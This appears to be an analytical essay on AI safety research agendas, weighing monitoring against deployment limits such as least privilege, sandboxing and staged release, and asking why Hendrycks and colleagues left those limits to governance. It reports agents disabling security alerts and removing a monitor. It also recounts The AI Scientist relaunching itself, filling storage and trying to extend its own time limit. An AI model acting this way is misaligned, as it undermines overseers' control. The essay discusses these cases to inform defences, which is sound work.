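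Customers have even less information, and often have to take an agent's limits on trust. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that researchers who compiled the MIT AI Agent Index examined 30 leading agents and found no disclosed internal safety evaluations for 25 of them and no testing by outsiders for 23. The developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these findings don't show that the agents' limits fail.

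Monitors depend on limits too. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had turned off security alerts and another had removed a monitor from a program. Least privilege should therefore also cover the monitor's own files and settings, with the monitor running under an account that the agent can't change.

The monitor, or whoever reads its alerts, also needs the power to intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that detection may achieve nothing if the warning doesn't reach anyone who can stop the system. They add that enforced permissions can prevent some harmful actions without anyone having to identify each one. A practical arrangement is to let the monitor suspend the agent's credentials when it detects a problem, which keeps the agent away from the company's files while somebody investigates.

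### Hazards nobody thought to restrict

A company can't write a specific rule against something it hasn't imagined, but monitoring can reveal what its rules don't cover. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with The AI Scientist, an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers.

The agent's developers had given it few restrictions. In one run, it wrote code that kept relaunching the agent until a person stepped in. In another, it saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

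Each of these problems is easy to prevent once somebody has seen it. The developers could stop the agent from launching new processes, set a minimum interval between saves, and keep the time limit in a file the agent can't edit. Reid and colleagues observe that such failures are often easier to spot in testing than to predict during design.

Even a monitor that misses 90% of cases can therefore reduce exposure long after its first alarm, if the company uses what it learns to set a limit. In the invented example, the new hazard gets past the monitor 9.2 times a month, or about 110 times a year. The monitor catches one case in the first month. If the company then works out the cause and removes the permission involved, and this ends the problem, the number of missed cases for the year stays at about 9.

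Learning from failures works only if the first few are survivable. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulations to isolated trials to small pilots, so that few people are exposed while developers are still finding out what can go wrong. The number of possible failures grows quickly as agents gain autonomy, and Reid and colleagues conclude that limits on deployment should complement monitoring rather than replace it.

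They also warn about limits that are too strict. A company that requires approval for every step may get little benefit from having an agent. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly accept that broader access can be justified where there are controls and evidence that they work.

### Does limiting an agent's power reduce hazard or exposure?

Hendrycks would object to the comparison because he counts control over an AI's power as reducing the hazard. In his scheme, taking away an agent's payment tool would not reduce exposure.

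One way to classify a measure is by whether it changes who or what the system can reach, which reduces exposure, or what the system is likely to do to the things it reaches, which reduces the hazard. Disconnecting an agent from a bank account reduces exposure because the agent can no longer touch the account. Training the agent to check invoices more carefully reduces the hazard. So does lowering its payment limit from $10,000 to $50, since the agent can still reach the account but each mistake does less damage.

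By this test, most limits on users and connections reduce exposure, while limits on autonomy can do either. Requiring approval for every payment keeps the agent from reaching the account by itself. Capping the number of payments reduces how often the account is exposed.

Other frameworks divide things up differently:

- *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring system for AI risks, counts public access and use in sensitive fields such as healthcare as exposure. It counts missing logs and missing human oversight as "residual risk", the risk left after safeguards. Restricting access would therefore lower the exposure score, and better monitoring would lower the other one.
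- One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, combines the ability to control a hazard and the ability to detect it in a single factor.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines continuous monitoring to include limiting a system's behaviour as well as observing it, so some deployment limits would count as monitoring.

The last definition uses one word for both the alarm and the response, which makes it hard to ask which measure is more direct. Keeping the two separate also makes it easier to see which one failed.

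A measure such as removing the payment tool lowers expected harm by the same amount under either label. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk, defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a given period and needs no separate exposure factor. In this framework, a system's risk can change with its deployment even if the model stays the same.

The labels "hazard" and "exposure" do matter if an analyst applies both to the same restriction. Suppose removing a permission halves the risk. If the analyst halves both the hazard score and the exposure score and then multiplies them, the calculated risk will fall by three-quarters instead of half.

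### Does monitoring encourage wider deployment?

Monitoring could make companies comfortable with using AI more widely, much as levees can attract building to a flood plain. In the invented example, monitoring prevents 72% of harmful actions, so the company could use agents about 3.6 times as much before harmful actions returned to 10 a month.

If the company quadrupled its use, to 4,000,000 actions, there would be 11.2 harmful actions even with the monitor, more than the 10 it had without monitoring at its original level of use. The company would also depend more on the monitor. If the monitor stopped working for a month, there would be 40 harmful actions, compared with 10 at the original level of use. A new hazard that the monitor caught only 10% of the time would cause 36.8 harmful actions.

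There is some evidence that monitoring leads to wider use. Anthropic had reserved one model for vetted organisations, then opened it to the public once it had classifiers to check requests. Koch and Wellbrock, who advise small and medium-sized companies on using agents, describe governance as "the condition that allows autonomy to leave the pilot". Their governance measures include quality monitoring, logs and a way to shut the agent down. They recommend that companies let agents handle standard cases under supervision only after the agents' performance is stable and these measures are in place.

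They also cite research on industrial companies that had built advanced agents but not put them into production, because they had no reliable way to check the agents' work. If a lack of checking holds deployment back, better checking should allow more deployment.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Koch and Wellbrock's paper presents a position without a new field study, and Anthropic's decision is a single case. Deployment is also growing for other reasons, including better models and competition. A study comparable to the one on US coastal subsidies would follow similar companies with and without monitoring, and count the connections each gave its agents and the approval requirements it dropped.

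Wider deployment can be reasonable. A company that quadruples its use of agents may also get four times the benefit, while each action is less likely to do harm than before. But customers whose data the agents handle may bear much of the harm without sharing in the benefit.

Monitoring may also make people less careful. Reid and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it usually works. They add that people who only supervise a task can lose the skill to do it themselves, which makes it harder to notice errors or take over.

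Limits can create false confidence too, as when OpenAI trusted its isolated test environment and ran no chain-of-thought monitors.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral researcher there, argue that much of AI safety depends on how people deploy a model rather than on the model itself. They made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

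Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, because the harmful content is on the page it links to. A model that a criminal asks to write the email doesn't have access to that page. To rule out helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails, including honest marketing.

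Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites can stop a phishing attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. These defences reduce exposure to the attack without restricting the model.

*AI safety is not a model property* allows some exceptions to its claim, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose between them. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because both allow exceptions.

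A monitor that sees one request at a time lacks context, much as the model does. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about investigating afterwards, because an investigator can read hundreds of requests from the same account and compare them with a known attack. The developer can then suspend the account, which protects later victims but comes too late for the first ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted in 2024 that there was little reliable evidence about how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

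Giving a model more context has its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a model would need a great deal of personal information to judge its users' intentions, and that giving it this information would violate the principle of least privilege and create new ways for data to leak. A monitor that reads all of a company's email poses the same problem, because it exposes the mail to a second system.

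In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, so they would focus on keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They recommend least privilege, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, as well as auditing and monitoring. They are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every action, because the person may end up approving everything, or the company may lose business to a less careful competitor.

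Part of their argument looks weaker after the events of 2026. They expected a system to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, and serious misbehaviour to lead to an immediate shutdown and redesign. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, and OpenAI had resumed the tests two days after a serious alert. This makes it harder to rely on companies' caution but strengthens the case for limits that a system can't get around.

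### The case for broad release

Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what AI systems can access, but they oppose most attempts to limit who can have a powerful model. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. Restrictions could also concentrate power in a few companies and keep useful tools from defenders.

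In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions delay access to dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To keep those abilities out of reach for longer, governments would need increasingly strict controls, including controls on open models. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and repair weaknesses in their software. In the risk equation, this mostly reduces vulnerability.

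They think a voluntary scheme for testing models before release could help if it gave defenders more time to prepare. They mainly object to measures that restrict companies because of possible harm, place the burden on toolmakers rather than criminals, and bypass the normal legislative process.

The point about rivals is a good objection to release restrictions, but it doesn't favour monitoring. A developer's monitor covers only its own model, so a criminal can avoid either measure by switching to another model. A company's limits on its own agents work regardless of what models other people have. For example, if the company blocks its email agent from sending files to strangers, that agent can't leak them by email.

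Some writers would leave release almost entirely to developers. *Radical Optionality* describes the position of Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst who favours "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but would not decide in advance which models companies may sell. Narayanan and Kapoor want somewhat more regulation. In their 2024 essay, they propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

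Such a rule would work best for models that people use through an online service. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, no outside host can see the use. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives up much of the monitoring as well as the control over access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that staged releases and access through an online interface leave more options open if misuse or unexpected harm occurs.

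Whether broad release with monitoring is sensible depends largely on how bad the first failures could be. If a new kind of scam cheats ten people before a company detects it, the company can suspend the accounts and email providers can update their filters, so fewer people are cheated later. But a limit has to be in place beforehand if the first failure could cause a war or shut down a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, so they don't dispute the clearest case that Stix and colleagues give for refusing a deployment altogether.

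## Why did the research agenda leave deployment limits largely to governance?

The stated reason is that the agenda was written for ML researchers. It treats policy as important work that belongs elsewhere, but it never explains why limits on deployment in particular fall outside its scope, so any fuller explanation is partly guesswork.

### What the authors say

Hendrycks and colleagues define their field as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. This definition assumes that people will adopt ML, so a researcher who starts from it is more likely to ask how to make a hospital's diagnostic model safer than whether the hospital should use one. The definition still allows the second question, since using ML for fewer things can also make its adoption more beneficial.

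The research agenda's main remarks on policy take up a few lines in its section on systemic safety. It says that policy and governance work "will be integral to safe deployment" and acknowledges that purely technical solutions have limits. It keeps to empirical ML research because its expected readers are mostly technical ML researchers. Later, it expresses strong support for research on AI policy but leaves it out for reasons of scope.

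Hendrycks and Mazeika separated technical research from policy in much the same way a year later. When they discuss how people might turn AI into weapons, they suggest several kinds of technical research, then add that policy work could also help but is outside the scope of their paper.

None of these passages explicitly assigns limits on release, connections or autonomy to governance. The agenda's authors chose to work on other problems, which in effect left those limits to governance.

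### Can an agenda distrust regulation and still leave policy out?

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying solely on regulation and economic incentives to make AI safe. Companies racing their competitors may neglect safety, as Boeing did when it rushed to build the 737 MAX and made unsafe design choices. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Governments usually write strong safety rules only after a catastrophe, and lobbying or fear of foreign rivals can weaken even those rules.

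The agenda warns only against relying on regulators alone, so it can still leave them the job of limiting deployment. If good rules are likely to arrive late, technical work in the meantime is worth more. The agenda also predicts that this work will improve the rules, because regulators can set higher and less intrusive standards once researchers have ready-made solutions. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that by the time of a future crisis, anomaly detection might be simple and reliable enough for governments to require it.

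Monitoring also relies on the companies that deploy AI systems. A company that rushes a product to market may also ignore an alarm, or leave some of its systems unmonitored to save money. According to the 2021 paper, Boeing pressured its inspectors. Better detectors don't remove that pressure, so monitoring needs governance too.

The argument for preparing solutions in advance also applies to deployment limits. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, access was suspended for other users too, which a proven way to check nationality would have prevented. Researchers could have worked on such a method without judging whether the order was wise.

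### Reasons the authors may have had

The explanations below are inferences. They fit the papers, but the authors don't give them as reasons for leaving out deployment limits.

The most convincing explanation is that deployment limits are hard to turn into benchmarks, the standard tests that ML researchers use to compare methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a problem is more tractable if it has measurable benchmarks and researchers are making progress on them. Anomaly detection suits benchmarking because a researcher can show a detector a mixture of ordinary and unusual images, measure how well it separates them, and publish a score for others to beat. In the 2021 paper's rough ratings of 12 problems, only anomaly detection received top marks for both importance and tractability, although Hendrycks and Mazeika lowered its tractability to the middle mark a year later.

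Decisions about who should have access to a model are much harder to score than monitoring methods, because they depend on what users would gain, who would bear the harm, and how much risk people are willing to accept. Researchers who want clear measures of progress would therefore tend to choose monitoring over release restrictions, even if the restrictions would reduce exposure more.

Another possible reason is that limiting deployment can reduce a system's economic usefulness. In a questionnaire to help researchers judge whether their work will reduce the most extreme risks, Hendrycks and Mazeika count a strong tradeoff against a system's capabilities or economic usefulness as evidence that an approach is not viable "without firm regulations to require it".

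The research agenda doesn't apply this test to deployment limits, but the most restrictive limits would do badly on it because they take away much of a system's usefulness. According to the test, such limits need regulation, which is a good reason to discuss them under governance.

The test doesn't count against every limit. For instance, Goel's agent completed no fewer tasks when unneeded passwords were removed. Another question in the same questionnaire penalises approaches that depend heavily on human reliability. This counts equally against requiring a person to approve each action and against monitors whose alarms a person has to answer.

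Researchers also lack the authority to impose limits. They can publish an anomaly detector that any company can install, but they can't restrict a company's product. This explains why researchers would leave decisions about who gets access to a model out of their agenda. It is a weaker reason for leaving out research on how to enforce those decisions, because researchers can publish a permission system as easily as a detector.

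Commercial interest is a less charitable explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. Two of the 2021 paper's four authors, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI, worked for companies that had an interest in releasing their products widely. However, the paper warns that companies may neglect safety to get ahead of competitors, and its other two authors were at the University of California, Berkeley. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both at universities when they wrote the 2022 paper, which also kept policy out of scope. Nothing in either paper shows that an employer influenced its contents.

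### Which deployment limits are research problems?

The line between research and governance is less clear than the agenda suggests. Besides least privilege, Hendrycks and Mazeika's principles of safe design include separation of duties, which means that no single agent can control a system alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not develop either principle into a separate research problem.

Some of their research problems are close to deployment limits, however. One, which they call power aversion, is to train models not to seek more power than they need. They suggest that before an agent begins a task, other models could predict what kinds of power the task requires, and how much. An administrator could use the same prediction to decide which permissions to grant the agent.

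The 2021 paper also assumes that access to some models will be restricted. Hendrycks and colleagues note that defending a model may be practical if its developer has not released it publicly and attackers can only send it queries. They also expect that some systems will be unsuitable for wide distribution and will have to run on secure computers, which is one reason they recommend research on cybersecurity. Keeping a model private is a deployment limit, and here the agenda asks ML researchers to help make it work.

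Most deployment limits combine a technical problem with a decision that research can inform but not settle.

| Limit | Technical problem | Decision for a company or government |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Predict which files and tools a task will need | How much usefulness to give up for safety |
| Isolation | Find out whether a model can escape its test environment | Which models must stay isolated |
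| Access tiers | Check who users are without collecting too much personal data | Who qualifies for each tier |
| Staged release | Work out how much use would reveal a rare failure | When to widen access or stop |

Suppose a model in staged release fails dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and failures are independent. A pilot of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, while a pilot of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Researchers can make this calculation, test its assumptions, and improve the odds that somebody notices a failure when it happens. But this technical work can't settle whether it is acceptable to expose that many users to the model.

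Researchers could create a benchmark for least privilege. They might give an agent 1,000 office tasks and have a program choose the agent's permissions for each. They would then count the tasks that failed for lack of access and the permissions the agent did not need. A program that granted everything would do well on the first count and badly on the second. Goel's experiment was a small step toward such a benchmark.

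Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that permissions already belonged to another field. Computer scientists have studied least privilege since the 1970s, and a sandbox works much the same way for any program. ML researchers were few, and they could add more by working on problems that only ML creates, such as hidden backdoors in a trained model. This was a strong argument in 2021, when the best-known language models mostly produced text and had few tools to restrict.

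The argument is weaker for agents that choose their own steps. Setting the right permissions for such an agent means predicting what it will try to do, which is partly an ML problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expected future systems to be more agent-like, and they warned that existing software engineering practices would not be enough to make ML systems safe. They also said their list of problems was not exhaustive. Leaving out permissions was therefore a reasonable choice of priorities for 2021, but the reasons for it don't show that the whole subject belongs to governance.

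### Hendrycks's later proposals

Hendrycks has since recommended deployment limits directly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, covers what companies and governments should do as well as what researchers should study. It proposes that developers offer dangerous capabilities only through controlled cloud services, after checking who their customers are, and that they show a model poses little risk of serious harm before publishing its weights.

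The same paper advises companies to avoid the riskiest uses of AI until researchers have shown that the systems are safe. Its examples include letting an AI system pursue an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, and using AI in critical infrastructure where shutting it down would be extremely costly. Avoiding the first use limits a system's autonomy, avoiding the second limits where it may operate, and neither limit requires anyone to detect a fault in the system beforehand.

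The authors also call for more technical research, including work on anomaly detectors that attackers can't easily fool. Their proposals against malicious use include both monitoring and restricted access. They organise their proposals by the source of the danger, such as malicious use or competition between developers, rather than by the factors in the risk equation.

This makes it unlikely that Hendrycks left limits out of the earlier papers because he opposed them. A change of audience is a better explanation, since companies or governments would have to carry out most of the later recommendations. His views may also have changed as models became more capable between 2021 and 2023. Either way, he did not revise the risk equation to match. His 2024 textbook still assigns monitoring to exposure, although a year earlier he had recommended several measures that reduce exposure more directly.

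*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) moves further towards governance. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They are mainly concerned with national security, and their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Nonproliferation means keeping terrorists and other hostile groups from getting what they need to build or run dangerous AI. The paper proposes that governments track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, and that developers protect the weights of their most capable models from theft. These measures limit who can come into contact with a powerful model, or use one against others, though the paper presents them as security policy. It also proposes safeguards inside the models, so that a malicious user who gets access will have less success.

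Deterrence is a more drastic kind of limit. "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if one country tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It is meant to stop a dangerous system from being built, so in the risk equation it reduces the hazard more clearly than exposure. It also has little in common with routine limits such as a restricted list of tools, which a company can apply without affecting anyone else.

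### How newer agendas divide the work

Research agendas from 2025 and 2026 often include deployment limits. They tend to treat limits on what an agent can do as technical research, and decisions about whether to release a model as governance.

A conference in Singapore produced two of these agendas, each with contributions from more than 100 people in companies, universities, governments and civil society. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers technical research and excludes AI policy, much as the ML safety agenda did. Its contributors add that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient, because safety also depends on how people study risks and apply the solutions.

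*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* excludes policy research but includes limits on autonomy among its research problems. It describes systems as harder to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous, but it is easy to control because it can do only one job and isn't very intelligent. Researchers can try to reduce any of the three properties.

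The contributors recommend sandboxing to limit autonomy, and suggest making models forget knowledge in dangerous fields to limit generality. They also want better ways to match a system's intelligence to its task, because many users ask simple questions that don't need the most capable model. Sandboxing is clearly a deployment limit. Matching intelligence to the task can be one too, since it means choosing a less powerful system for a particular use.

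The agenda places sandboxing under avoiding hazardous capabilities, but this classification is debatable. A model in a sandbox still has all its abilities, and the sandbox only limits how much it can reach, which is a matter of exposure. The placement isn't inconsistent, because the agenda isn't organised around the risk equation, but it shows that research on reducing exposure may appear under another name.

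The 2026 agenda also treats one kind of staged release as a research method. It recommends studying how AI affects users' mental health through real-world trials in which developers widen access gradually, as in clinical trials of a drug. A small first stage limits the number of people exposed and produces evidence about whether to continue.

A companion report on agents gives more practical detail. It makes least privilege the first of its ten principles. It recommends that developers restrict agents' permissions to the current task, that deployers decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and that cloud platforms provide isolated environments. The report also notes that Singapore's government and China's industry ministry already recommend least privilege for agents, though it is not yet an enforceable rule. The subject therefore involves both research and governance, and the contributors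 present it that way.

They also give a reason to leave the larger share to governance. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If that is right, more sandbox research would have done little for companies that already had adequate sandboxes and did not use them. It would help more with agents that can escape existing sandboxes.

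Hendrycks is one of many contributors to both Singapore agendas, so his involvement doesn't show that he wrote or influenced the parts on limiting autonomy, or that he now considers such limits part of ML safety research.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the University of Oxford, gives more attention to the decision to deploy. It lists unresolved questions at each stage of risk management and who is best placed to answer them. It classifies each problem by whether it reflects a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to apply what people already know.

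One problem in the research agenda is how companies should oversee models that they use only internally. The agenda assigns this problem to developers' safety and policy teams, outside evaluators and regulators. It classifies the problem as a failure of implementation, meaning that the main obstacle is that companies and governments haven't put suitable oversight in place. It suggests adapting rules from other industries that handle dangerous things before the public sees them, such as those for laboratories that work with toxins.

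Another problem, raised by Ziosi and colleagues, is when developers should rely on a safety case to justify a deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, but it can't rule out unknown risks. Ziosi and colleagues assign this problem to safety engineers and AI researchers as well as to developers, standards bodies and regulators. The decision to deploy is a matter of governance, but what evidence could justify it is also a technical question.

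The same is true of choosing between releasing a model, delaying it and restricting it. Other fields have methods for such choices. Planners facing climate risks, for example, sometimes test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most. Ziosi and colleagues report that such methods are largely untested for the most advanced AI. Researchers could test them on past releases, even though a company or a regulator would still make the final choice.

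Their account of monitoring also differs from the ML safety agenda's. They write that monitoring mainly supports "detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction", and that its value depends on whether it leads to a suitable response in time. Their examples of responses include human review, returning a system to an earlier version, and restricting access, which is itself a deployment limit.

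Ziosi and colleagues don't list permissions or sandboxing among their open problems in reducing risk. They restrict that part of the paper to the safety of models and systems, and leave security for later work. Least privilege began as a security principle, so it can still be overlooked if ML researchers leave it to security specialists while risk managers leave security out of scope.
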